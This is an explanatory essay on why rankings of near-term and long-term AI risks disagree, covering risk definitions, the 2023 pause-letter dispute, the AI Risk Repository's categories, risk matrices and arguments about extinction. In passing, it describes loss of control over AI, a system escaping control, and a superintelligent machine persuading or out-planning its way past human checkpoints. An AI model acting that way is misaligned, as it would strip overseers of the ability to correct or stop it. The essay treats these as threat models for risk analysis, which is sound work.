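# How near-term and long-term AI risks are ranked by severity, and why the rankings disagree

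## What is being compared: near-term and long-term AI risks

The risks of artificial intelligence (AI) range from hiring software that turns down qualified women to engineered pandemics and machines that nobody can switch off. Researchers, companies, governments and pollsters have tried to rank these risks by severity, and their rankings differ. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a panel of 272 experts put weapons and dangerous AI capabilities near the top. But when Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans, it found that job loss was the most common fear.

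The two groups answered different questions, so the results alone don't prove that either group is mistaken, though one may be. Saeri and colleagues asked specialists how probable each level of harm was, from negligible to catastrophic, for 24 risks up to late 2030. Anthropic asked its respondents which of 20 possible harms concerned them personally and how worried they were. People can also answer the same question differently because they expect different things to happen or care about different things. Disputes over AI risk tend to mix these three causes of disagreement, and question wording is the easiest to separate out.

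### What "worst" can mean

A family of four lives beside a river, in a house with a steep staircase. The staircase and the river are **hazards**, sources of possible harm. **Likelihood** is the probability that a given harm occurs within a stated period. In this example, the chance that somebody sprains an ankle on the stairs this year is one in two, and the chance of a flood that drowns all four is one in a thousand. **Severity** is how bad the harm is if it occurs, so the flood is far more severe than the sprain. **Expected harm** is the sum, over possible outcomes, of probability times size of harm. If a sprain means two days in bed and each drowning takes forty years of life, the family's expected harm is one day a year from the stairs and about 58 days a year from the river.

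**Concern** is what people report worrying about. This family may not worry about the stairs or the river but worry a lot about burglars, because of a break-in down the street last month. **Priority** is what should get attention or money first, and it also depends on what anybody can do. A handrail for the stairs may well come first, because it takes an afternoon to fit, whereas the family would have to move house to avoid the river. If asked for the worst risk, family members could name the stairs, the river or the burglars while agreeing on all the facts.

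Work on AI also blurs the line between severity and expected harm. As Saeri and colleagues note, ISO 31000, a general standard for risk management, advises organisations to rank risks by impact weighted by likelihood. That amounts to expected harm, and the "severity" scores in their own study are close to it. Each score is an average over the probabilities that experts gave to five levels of harm, so it already includes likelihood.

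A **catastrophic risk** is a risk of harm above some large threshold, which varies between studies. Saeri and colleagues set it at, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, while a forecasting tournament they compare their figures with set it at 800 million deaths. Under the first definition, a computer failure that kills nobody can count as a catastrophe if it costs enough. The narrower term **existential risk** means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects.

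### Four distinctions inside two words

Writers on AI usually sort hazards by time. A **near-term risk** comes from existing or imminent systems, with harm that has already begun or that people expect within a few years. A **long-term risk** is expected either later or from much more capable systems, and the harm is often extreme in scale. Defining long-term risk by either timing or capability can make the categories overlap, since a much more capable system might arrive soon, and a system already in use might do damage that lasts for generations.

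Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, went through the definitions that researchers had offered and found that they mixed several ideas, sometimes within one sentence. The policy researcher Miles Brundage, for instance, had defined near-term issues by date, as those society is dealing with today, and long-term issues by technology, as those that arise mainly once AI is much more advanced. A White House report had simply equated long-term concerns with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at or above the human level. Prunkl and Whittlestone separated the mixture into four dimensions:

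- *Capabilities*: whether the concern is with current AI systems or with much more advanced ones.
- *Impacts*: whether the effects on society fall now or much further in the future.
- *Certainty*: whether the problem is well understood or speculative.
- *Extremity*: whether to look at harms of every size or mainly at the very largest.

Capabilities, impacts, certainty and extremity are all matters of degree. "Near" and "long" might describe the timing of capabilities or of impacts. Certainty and extremity need not relate to time, and Prunkl and Whittlestone treat them as motives. Some researchers choose a problem because they are more certain about it, others because so much is at stake. These motives conflict because the largest harms tend to have the least evidence.

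Applied to three hazards, the scheme gives roughly this:

| Hazard | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring tools | Current systems | Now, with possible effects on inequality for decades | High that bias occurs, lower for its lasting effects | Many people harmed, seldom fatally |
| AI-assisted bioweapons | Current or somewhat better systems | Possibly within a few years | Low, since it depends on how much the AI really helps an attacker | Up to millions of deaths or more |
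| Loss of control over AI | Small failures with current systems; an irreversible loss would need far more capable ones | Disputed, from years to many decades | Low | Up to human extinction |

Biased hiring seems a clear example of a near-term risk, but classifying it only that way leaves out its possible long-term effects on inequality. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices from today's algorithms could have irreversible consequences for inequality. *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond 'near-term' and 'long-term'*, a University of Cambridge essay on the same theme, describes more concretely how algorithmic bias, technological unemployment and the concentration of power in a few companies could together lock in far more extreme inequality than exists now.

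Bioweapons don't fit neatly into either the near-term or the long-term category, because the harm is speculative and could be enormous but could also come soon. Loss of control is the standard example of a long-term risk, but "long-term" there describes the kind of AI system involved more than when the harm would occur. A person who expects rapid progress in AI will expect loss of control this decade, while a sceptic will expect it in the next century or never, even if they agree entirely about how bad it would be.

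The hazards that concern experts also differ from those that concern the public mostly in certainty and extremity, rather than in timing. Saeri and colleagues asked their panel about a five-year period, so the weapons that concern the experts are as near-term as the job losses that concern the public.

People who confuse the dimensions can end up rebutting a claim their opponent never made. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni responded in 2016 with survey data showing that experts did not expect superhuman AI any time soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never assumed it was close. Prunkl and Whittlestone conclude that, although the debate was framed around timing, Etzioni and Bostrom differed mainly over how important and tractable it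 was to work on the problem already. They find that such disputes rest on empirical disagreements, such as how fast AI will advance, and normative ones, such as whether people alive now have a stronger claim on us than people not yet born.

Dividing risks into near-term and long-term also tends to obscure the medium term. The University of Cambridge essay cites the Collingridge dilemma, in which nobody can predict a technology's effects well early on, and by the time the effects are clear it is often too late to change them. The essay proposes studying what current research trends could lead to over the next 5 to 15 years, a period for which there is some evidence and still time to act.

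### Two camps, and the quarrel of 2023

The terms "near-term" and "long-term" persist partly because they refer to groups of people as well as groups of problems. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called these people "presentists" and "futurists". In his account, after early researchers' predictions of human-level machines failed, most of the field retreated to narrow, practical systems and became wary of grand forecasts. Then, within a few years of each other, deep learning produced useful applications, with visible harms to study, and Bostrom's book brought the older speculation back into serious discussion. The presentists thought the speculation distracted from real problems, while the futurists thought present problems were small compared with what might be coming.

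Baum thought the more important division was between researchers who build AI for its intellectual interest and those who build it to benefit society. He thought presentists and futurists in the second group could cooperate on professional norms, technical methods for making any AI more beneficial, and policy. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh similarly argued that policies and research directions chosen for today's problems may shape the long-run outcome. They added that people working on today's problems could use the forecasting and contingency planning done by those focused on long-term risks. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) also argued for an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same policy for different reasons.

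Even so, a public quarrel broke out two years later. In late March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 2,000 people signed within days, and more than 31,000 eventually did. The letter warned of propaganda and the automation of jobs as well as the loss of control of civilisation, so it was not only about distant dangers. Its first footnote cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models.

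Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and their co-authors on that paper did not welcome the citation. On 31 March they published a reply through DAIR (2023), a research institute Gebru founded. They wrote that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, including worker exploitation, data theft, an explosion of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They blamed longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions, and called it a dangerous ideology. They also objected to the phrase "powerful digital minds", saying it shifts responsibility from the companies that build systems to the systems themselves. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quotes Mitchell as saying, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

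The two sides agreed on more than their tone suggests. Both wanted regulation, supported watermarks to distinguish real from synthetic media, and said that unelected technology leaders should not decide these matters. They disagreed about which harms deserved the attention that a famous letter can attract, and neither text includes a measurement that could settle this.

Two months later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence saying that preventing human extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories.

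The sentence doesn't rank AI risks, although people often cite it as evidence that experts put extinction first. It gives no probability or date, and it compares extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, not with other AI risks such as discrimination or unemployment. A signatory could think extinction very unlikely and still want governments to work on it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) adds that it is crucial to address the harms people already feel.

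### A common list of 24 risks

To compare rankings, researchers need a common list of risks, but for a long time they had dozens of incompatible ones. The word "privacy" might appear in two lists and refer to different harms. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a project based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), set out to merge these lists.

In April 2024 they searched Scopus, a database of academic literature, and seven preprint servers for documents that proposed a general classification of AI risks. Two of them screened the titles and abstracts, using a machine-learning tool to put likely candidates first. They then checked the works these documents cited and the works that cited them, and asked experts to suggest missing documents. This process produced 43 documents. By March 2025, later additions had brought the total to 65 documents containing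 1,612 separate risks. Saeri and colleagues give newer counts of 74 frameworks and 1,725 risks.

To sort the entries, Slattery and colleagues used a method called best-fit framework synthesis. They started from an existing classification, tried to place every risk in it, and changed the categories wherever something would not fit, until the scheme could take the whole collection. They coded each risk as its original authors had presented it, without reinterpreting it. The result has seven domains and 24 categories, given here in shortened form:

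| Domain | Risk categories |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; exposure to toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; security vulnerabilities and attacks |
| Misinformation | False or misleading information; loss of consensus reality |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation |
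| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency and autonomy |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Power centralization; inequality and decline in employment quality; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks |

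A second classification records whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether they do so on purpose, and whether the risk occurs before or after the system is deployed. This timing category does not distinguish near-term from long-term risks.

The Repository records which risks people have written about, and how often a risk is mentioned is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Competitive dynamics, the pressure on rival developers or states to release unsafe systems early, accounts for 1% of the entries, yet the 2026 expert panel put it among the five most severe risks. The search also covered only English-language documents and excluded those about a single kind of risk. The average document mentioned 8 of the 24 categories and none mentioned all of them, so before 2024 many authors could not have ranked the same risks even if they had agreed about everything else.

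The categories also differ in kind. Fraud is a harm to a victim, while governance failure and competitive dynamics are conditions that make other harms more likely, so a high rating for either may partly count fraud, accidents and weapons a second time. Some hazards fit more than one category. As Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, an AI system that helps someone make a pathogen plausibly belongs under both weapons and dangerous capabilities, although the compilers filed each entry under one heading. Job loss, the top fear in the American survey, has no category of its own. It is grouped with worse working conditions and workers' dependence on their employers under "inequality and decline in employment quality", so an expert's rating of that category doesn't show how severe they consider job loss alone.

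## How the choice of measure changes the order

People who agree on every probability can still disagree about which AI risk is worst, because one looks at the chance of harm, another at the average outcome and a third at the most extreme case. Three hazards are enough to show this. The numbers below are invented to keep the arithmetic easy, and each covers the next five years:

- Hazard A, perhaps faulty medical software, has a 90% chance of killing 1,000 people.
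- Hazard B, perhaps an engineered virus, has a 0.1% chance of killing 2 million.
- Hazard C, perhaps an AI system that escapes control, has a 0.001% chance of killing 8 billion, roughly everyone alive.

If a hazard doesn't strike, nobody dies from it.

| Measure | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of any harm | 90% | 0.1% | 0.001% | A, B, C |
| Median outcome | 1,000 deaths | 0 | 0 | A, then B and C level |
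| Expected deaths | 900 | 2,000 | 80,000 | C, B, A |
| Worst case | 1,000 deaths | 2 million | 8 billion | C, B, A |
| Expected deaths, ignoring probabilities under 0.01% | 900 | 2,000 | ignored | B, A |
| Chance of more than a million deaths | 0 | 0.1% | 0.001% | B, C, A |
| Average score on a 1-to-5 severity scale | 3.7 | 1.004 | 1.00004 | A, B, C |

Each hazard comes first on at least two measures, though the beliefs behind every row are the same.

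### What each measure picks out

To find the median outcome, imagine replaying the five years many times and lining up the results from best to worst. The median is the result in the middle. B and C kill nobody in most replays, so their median is zero, as it is for any hazard with a less than even chance of striking. (Surveys of forecasters often report a median too, but that is usually the middle respondent's answer, which is a different thing.)

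Expected deaths are 900 for A (0.9 × 1,000), 2,000 for B (0.001 × 2 million) and 80,000 for C (0.00001 × 8 billion). An insurer with thousands of similar policies has good reason to use expected losses, since its average loss per policy will be close to that figure. Hazard C has no repeated cases to average over. It kills either nobody or everybody, so 80,000 deaths is not a possible outcome. People who favour expected harm can reply that somebody still has to decide how much to spend on preventing C, and that a sensible decision must consider both its size and its probability.

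C's lead depends on a probability that nobody could measure. If the true chance were one in 10 million instead of one in 100,000, C's expected deaths would fall to 800 and it would come last. Nobody could tell those two probabilities apart from a record of past cases. By contrast, an error of a few percentage points in A's probability hardly changes its total.

This is one reason to ignore probabilities below some cut-off. Without one, anybody who can describe a large enough disaster can put it at the top of the list by giving it a tiny probability. But a cut-off also has arbitrary effects. Over a century, at the same rate of risk, C's probability would be about 0.02%, above the 0.01% line, so C would return to first place. And if an analyst divided hazard B into twenty kinds of virus, each with a 0.005% chance, all twenty would fall below the line and B would vanish from the ranking, though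 the danger from viruses would be unchanged.

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, objected to expressing risk as probability times consequence. That formula can give an improbable disaster and a frequent nuisance the same value, and they thought a single number was "not a big enough concept" for risk. They defined a risk as a set of triplets, each containing a scenario, its probability and its damage. An analyst sorts the scenarios by damage and adds up their probabilities, starting with the most damaging. The resulting curve gives, for each level of damage, the probability of suffering at least that much.

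For the three invented hazards the curves are simple. A's is a flat line at 90% that drops to zero beyond 1,000 deaths. B's is a much lower line that runs out to 2 million, and C's is lower still and runs to 8 billion. Most of the measures in the table are features of these curves:

- The height at the left-hand end is the chance of any harm.
- The point where the line stops is the worst case.
- The area underneath is expected deaths.
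- The height at one million deaths is the chance of a catastrophe, if that is where the analyst sets the threshold. At 800 million deaths, the forecasting tournament's threshold, only C would register.

The rankings differ because the hazards' curves cross. If one hazard's curve lay above another's at every point, almost any measure would rank the first hazard higher.

The curve can also be read in the other direction, from a probability to a loss. Finance does this with value-at-risk, which is how much a portfolio could lose at a specified probability level. *Summarizing Risk Using Risk Measures and Risk Indices* (MacKenzie, 2015) includes it among its examples of risks reduced to a single number. Applied to deaths at the 1% level, value-at-risk is 1,000 for A and zero for both B and C. At 0.05%, B ranks first with 2 million deaths, and at 0.0001%, C ranks first with 8 billion. At 50%, the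 measure is the median, and as the level nears zero, it approaches the worst case. An analyst who is free to choose the level can therefore rank any of the three hazards first without stating anything false.

### Averaging scores from 1 to 5

Researchers who ask experts about many risks often use a short severity scale instead of counting deaths. On such a scale, no harm might score 1, a loss of 1,000 lives 4, and a loss of more than a million 5. Saeri and colleagues used a similar scale, and MIT FutureTech's chart of their results, *Severity × Likelihood*, shows each risk's probability-weighted average score.

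Hazard A's average score is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.7. B's is 0.001 × 5 + 0.999 × 1 = 1.004, and C's is 1.00004. C could kill everyone alive, yet it scores almost the same as a hazard that does nothing, which would score 1. C would need a 67.5% chance of causing human extinction to score as high as A's 90% chance of 1,000 deaths, since 0.675 × 5 + 0.325 × 1 is also 3.7.

Part of the problem is that the scale is **ordinal**, meaning its numbers give only an order. Places in a race are ordinal too, and the runner who came second may have lost by a tenth of a second or by an hour. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) points out that addition and multiplication have no defined meaning on such a scale, though risk analysts routinely do both. Any other set of rising numbers would describe the same order equally well. If the five levels were numbered 0, 1, 100, 1,000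 and 1,000,000, the averages would be 900 for A, 1,000 for B and 10 for C, and B would come first.

No renumbering of the levels would put C above B. The top level covers both 2 million deaths and 8 billion, so B and C get the same severity score, and B is a hundred times as likely.

Severity scales also tend to be roughly logarithmic, so that each step up multiplies the harm instead of adding a fixed amount. This is useful because, as Krisper notes, a scale from 0 to 100 in equal steps of 0.1 would need 1,000 levels, whereas a logarithmic scale can cover the range with about four. But averaging logarithms reduces the weight of the largest harms, even if the scale has no top level. On a scale that scores each harm by its power of ten, 1,000 deaths is 3, 2 million is about 6.3 and 8 billion is about 9.9. The averages are then 2.7 for A, 0.006 for B and 0.0001 for C. C would kill 8 million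 times as many people as A but scores only about three times as high, which is far too little to offset its tiny probability.

Readers also find these scales hard to interpret. In *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) gave 1,273 members of the public in Britain information about invented flood risks and told all of them that each level was five times the one before. Some saw levels labelled 1 to 5, while others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. On questions comparing risks, people with the 1-to-5 labels averaged 7.6 out of 18, and those with the larger labels averaged 10.4. The advantage remained when the researchers left out questions that people could answer by reading the larger labels directly. Specialists have trouble too. Sutherland and colleagues cite a survey of professional ecologists in which 56% correctly interpreted graphs with logarithmic axes,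 compared with 93% for ordinary ones.

An average score is useful for comparing what experts expect in the middle of the range. It is a poor guide to the **tail probability**, the probability assigned to the worst outcomes on a scale, so a reader concerned about catastrophe needs to see that figure separately. Plotting the average against likelihood doesn't solve the problem. The chart from MIT FutureTech plots average severity against the probability of at least "substantial" harm, and its caption describes risks in the upper right as needing immediate attention. Hazard A would be in that corner and C at the bottom left. Because both axes are calculated from the same probabilities, the chart has no separate corner for severe but improbable risks.

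### Risk matrices

A **risk matrix** is meant to keep likelihood and severity separate. It is a grid with categories of likelihood along one side and categories of impact along the other, and each cell has a rating, usually a colour or a score. Britain's National Risk Register, military safety standards and World Health Organization guidance on outbreaks use such grids.

AI developers have received the same advice. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of measures for general-purpose AI, describes a matrix with five levels of likelihood and five of severity, and scores a risk by multiplying the two levels. In its example, a likelihood below 1% is level 1 and one above 90% is level 5. Mild inconvenience is level 1 severity, and a death or more than $10 million of damage is level 5.

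All three invented hazards would get a 5 for severity on this grid, because a single death is enough for the top level. B and C would both get a 1 for likelihood and a total of 5, though C's expected deaths are forty times B's. Hazard A is on the border of the top likelihood level, so it would score 20 or 25 depending on rounding. The levels are examples, and a company worried about catastrophes could set higher thresholds, but any grid with five rows will still put some very different harms in the same row.

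A risk matrix can give identical ratings to risks of very different size, a problem that Cox (2008) named **range compression** in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* He calculated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example fewer than one in ten. Centring bias, people's tendency to avoid the ends of a scale, can make this worse. JPT's *Risk management*, a review of 30 petroleum-engineering papers that use risk matrices, lists this bias among the method's known deficiencies.

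Cox also showed that a matrix can rank the smaller risk higher. Krisper retells one of Cox's examples, based on an American military standard. One fault spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, while another spills ten pounds once a week. Both are frequent enough for the top frequency category, but the standard would class the one-ounce spill as negligible and the ten-pound spill as marginal or critical. The matrix therefore rates the small spill a medium risk and the large one a high risk. Over a week, however, the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds, more than five times the amount from the other fault.

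Reversals are most likely when severe events are rare and mild ones common, as with hazards A, B and C. An example is a matrix with two levels on each axis, where both scales run from 0 to 1, the border is at 0.5, and each hazard's frequency and severity add up to 0.75. A hazard with a frequency of 0.7 and a severity of 0.05 has one high rating, so it falls in a medium cell, though its frequency times severity is only 0.035. A hazard with a frequency of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 has two low ratings, so it falls in the low cell, though its product is 0.14. Every hazard in the medium cells has a lower product than every hazard in the low cell. Cox wrote that a matrix can be "worse than useless" in these conditions, because choosing at random would do better.

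In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) used real data to check how much this matters. They examined twelve infections that a blood transfusion can pass on, using Canadian figures for how common each was among donors or in the population. The more severe infections tended to be rarer, with a correlation of −0.81 between severity and frequency. As Cox would have predicted, the "low risk" category covered risks that differed by a factor of a thousand. But the matrix never put a smaller risk in a higher category than a larger one. The researchers had to add four invented data points, based on the pattern in the real ones, to produce a reversal.

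They concluded that the flaw was real but had limited practical effect, at least for these data. Their severity figures, which ran from 10 for a mild infection to 100,000 for HIV, were also judgements, so the test compares the matrix with another set of estimates, not with known harm. They would keep matrices to start discussion about what could go wrong and how well prepared an organisation is, but would not use the colours to make the decision. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) adds that matrices are easy to use and let a company consider catastrophic AI risks alongside its ordinary ones.

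Krisper is more critical of matrices and wants analysts to replace them with ranges and probability distributions. Kaplan and Garrick had already answered the usual objection, that new hazards offer no data for a distribution, by arguing that probability expresses incomplete knowledge and that people therefore need it precisely when data are lacking. The case for numbers seems stronger for AI, even if the numbers are guesses. A colleague can see that a guess of one in 100,000 makes C the largest risk and one in 10 million makes it the smallest, and can ask what the guess is based on. A matrix cell marked "very unlikely, catastrophic" covers both guesses and so hides the disagreement.

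### Harms without a common unit

AI hazards may cause deaths, financial losses, rights violations or weaker democratic norms, and ranking them on one list requires a rate of exchange between these harms. The example matrix in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* puts one death at the same severity level as a $10 million loss. Saeri and colleagues used catastrophe thresholds of a million deaths or $100 billion, which implies $100,000 per death, a hundredth of the matrix's figure.

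A difference of that size can change a ranking. Suppose, again using invented figures, that AI-enabled fraud had a 50% chance of costing $200 billion, an expected loss of $100 billion. At $100,000 per death, that loss would be equivalent to a million deaths, and fraud would rank above C's 80,000. At $10 million per death, it would be equivalent to 10,000 deaths, and C would rank higher.

Neither document presents these thresholds as a considered monetary value for a life. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the anchors for different harms may not be equivalent, and suggest that "authoritarian lock-in", meaning a dictatorship that nobody can remove, might belong closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. They also say that experts may have focused on one kind of harm, such as financial loss, if it was easier to quantify. Two experts could therefore give the same risk the same score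 even if one was thinking of deaths and the other of harm to elections.

Kaplan and Garrick's method can avoid the conversion by giving each kind of damage its own axis. The curve then becomes a surface, which shows the probability of losing more than a given number of lives and more than a given amount of property. This keeps all the information, but it produces a ranking only when one hazard is worse on every axis. Otherwise somebody has to choose weights, and as *Risk assessment at AGI companies* says of risk matrices, no single answer is correct. People who agree on the facts can choose different weights because they value things differently, and some will refuse to trade certain rights for any amount of money.

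### Causes, effects and how finely to divide them

A ranking also depends on how its compilers divide the risks into categories. Kaplan and Garrick advised that categories of scenarios should be mutually exclusive, so that no event appears twice. A category for a cause, such as competitive dynamics in the list of 24 AI risks, breaks this rule.

Suppose that half the expected deaths from hazards B and C happen because rival companies rush out unsafe systems. Adding "competition" to the list as a fourth hazard, with an expected toll of 41,000 deaths, puts it second, far ahead of B. The four entries now add up to 123,900 expected deaths, although the true total is still 82,900. Ranking causes is reasonable for a government deciding where to intervene, since a single policy against competition might reduce several harms. But it misleads readers who take competition's high rank as evidence of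 harm beyond that from B and C.

Dividing a hazard has the opposite effect, because each part gets a lower rating than the whole. If an analyst split hazard C into a hundred equally likely ways of losing control, each would account for 800 expected deaths, and all hundred would rank below A. Whoever writes the list therefore partly determines the ranking before anyone rates the hazards, for example by treating discrimination as one item and loss of control as several, or the reverse.

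Any list of dangers will be incomplete. Kaplan and Garrick recommended adding an "other" category for scenarios nobody has thought of and assigning it a probability too. Without this category, the list gives unforeseen hazards a probability of zero.

### Harms that cannot be undone

Two harms of the same size can differ in whether people can recover from them. A simple way to account for this is to treat permanence as a form of severity. The British National Health Service criteria that Vatanpour and colleagues adapted put irreversible health effects in the highest severity level, together with deaths. That works for a hospital, but it would put one permanent injury in the same level as a permanent change to a whole society.

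How much permanence counts also depends on the **survey horizon**, the period a question asks about. An accident that kills 1,000 people and a lasting change that kills 200 people a year kill the same number over five years, but over fifty years the lasting change kills ten times as many. Someone who answers a five-year question strictly will count only the part of a permanent harm that falls within those five years, while another person may count all of it. Their scores will then look as though they disagree about the facts.

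Irreversible harms also leave no chance to learn from them. Engineers can study a failure of hazard A and repair the software, but nobody would be left to do so after C. This is an argument for acting on irreversible hazards early, while the evidence is still weak, and it doesn't depend on the more disputed question of how to value future generations.

### From the worst risk to the first priority

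The family by the river could put a handrail first because it was easy to fit. This is an example of **tractability**, how much a given effort would reduce a risk. Priority also depends on **neglectedness**, how little effort is already going into the problem. The same money often achieves more on a neglected problem because nobody has yet taken the cheap, obvious steps.

Suppose a government has $10 million to spend. Testing the medical software would cut the chance of hazard A from 90% to 60%, which prevents 300 expected deaths. Spending the money on hazard C would reduce that hazard's probability by one part in a thousand and prevent 80. A should get the money, though C's expected toll is almost ninety times as large. But if hospitals have already paid for the tests, another $10 million of testing might find only a few remaining faults and prevent 10 deaths, and then C should get it. Each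 hazard's expected harm before anybody acts is the same in both cases.

Even a ranking that takes all this into account doesn't show how best to divide a budget. *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?* (Cox, 2009) criticises the common practice of funding items in order of rank until the money runs out. This doesn't achieve the largest reduction in risk when the benefits of different defences are uncertain and tend to rise or fall together. For instance, the two top-ranked defences against an engineered virus might both rely on the same untested detection method. If the method failed, a government that had funded both would get no protection from either, but it would still have some if it had replaced one of them with a lower-ranked defence that didn't use the method.

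## Arguments for putting present harms or distant catastrophes first

Adding up expected harm requires deciding whose losses count. A total can include or exclude people who won't be born for centuries, and it can give extra weight to people who already face injustice. These choices help explain why some people would put extinction first even at a low probability, while others would put biased hiring first even though it seldom kills anyone.

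### The value of preventing extinction

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people see a bigger difference between the first two outcomes, but he believed the difference between the last two was "very much greater". Survivors of the 99% war could rebuild. Civilisation began only a few thousand years ago and the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion, so nearly all of civilisation's possible history is still ahead.

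The argument has roughly these steps:

1. If people avoid extinction, human history could last vastly longer than it has so far.
2. That future would contain an enormous amount of value.
3. Losing this value would be bad, even though the people who would have enjoyed it would never exist to miss it.
4. Extinction is therefore far worse than a disaster that kills nearly everyone but leaves survivors who can recover.

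Parfit pointed out that people with very different values could accept this. Utilitarians could accept it because of the lost happiness, and people who see little value in a mere sum of happiness could accept it because of the lost science, art and progress towards a just world.

Nick Bostrom turned the argument into a claim about priorities in his 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. He assumed that the Earth could support a billion people at a time for Parfit's billion years, and that each would live for about a century. That makes 10 million billion future lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point would then save 100 million lives on average, so Bostrom thought people who want to help humanity as a whole should concentrate on existential risk. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe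 in the next hundred years at one in six, and the chance of one from AI with goals that conflict with ours at one in ten.

People who hold a **person-affecting view** reject the third step. On this view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist lose nothing. With 8 billion people alive, the war that kills 99% kills 7.92 billion, and the war that kills everyone kills another 80 million. The difference between peace and the first war, which Parfit thought was the smaller one, is therefore 99 times as large as the difference between the two wars. Extinction is still the worst outcome because it kills everyone alive, but Bostrom's 10 million billion future lives don't count.

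Parfit answered that causing someone to exist might benefit that person, though he claimed only that this belief is defensible. If it was good for you that a doctor saved your life moments after it began, he asked, must you deny that it was good for you that it began at all? In *Appendix B* of *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) raises another problem for person-affecting views. Most people think it matters a great deal to avoid creating lives full of suffering, but this is hard to explain on a view that gives no weight to adding happy lives. Ord concludes that preventing extinction is imperative even after allowing for theories on which extinction is a matter of indifference. Better forecasts of AI progress wouldn't settle these disagreements, because they are about values.

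Other critics accept that future lives count but distrust Bostrom's multiplication. Nobody could detect a change of a millionth of a percentage point in the risk of extinction, or even tell whether a policy had raised or lowered it. A law that slowed down careful AI developers, for instance, might help reckless ones overtake them. Setting priorities by such tiny effects therefore means guessing whether a policy helps or harms. Defenders can reply that the case about AI doesn't need tiny probabilities, because if Ord's estimate of one in ten is anywhere near right, preventing an AI catastrophe is a sensible precaution against a substantial risk.

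But the evidence for the larger probabilities is weak. Ord's figures are his own judgements, and he warned that each could easily be three times too high or too low. There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, and no tested model of how one would happen. Nearly four years later, in *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord discussed AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics as four of the biggest risks, but his second judgement is not independent support for his first.

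Some sceptics think the probability of catastrophe must be low because people would have many chances to prevent it. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) call these chances checkpoints in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. For the catastrophe to happen, people would first have to build a superintelligent system, meaning one far better than humans at almost every mental task. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer was "don't build one". People would also have to give up control of the resources the system runs on, automate the whole economy, let the system have access to terrible weapons, and fail to switch it off.

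Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the later checkpoints would work, because a machine much better than people at planning and persuading might get past them. The earlier checkpoints are more promising, but they work only if people take the danger seriously in time. The 2023 pause letter was an attempt to use one of these earlier checkpoints. The checkpoints therefore give people a reason to prepare to use them, but only a weak reason to ignore the danger.

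High probabilities also create a problem for the claim that the future is vast. If the risk stayed at one in six in every century, humanity could expect to survive only about five centuries, a tiny fraction of Parfit's billion years. To expect a long future, a pessimist also has to believe that the danger is temporary. If the risk fell to one in 10,000 per century after this one, the expected future would be about 8,300 centuries. The philosopher David Thorstad thinks this dependence on extinction risk is a serious challenge to longtermism. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of his work, calls his papers important but argues that the challenge fails. A pessimist who wants to rely on the far future needs separate evidence that the risk is high now and that it will later be very low.

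### Discounting the future

Economists often reduce the weight of future costs and benefits by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. At 3% a year, a death 50 years from now would count about 23% as much as a death today (1/1.03⁵⁰ ≈ 0.23), and a death 100 years from now would count about 5% as much.

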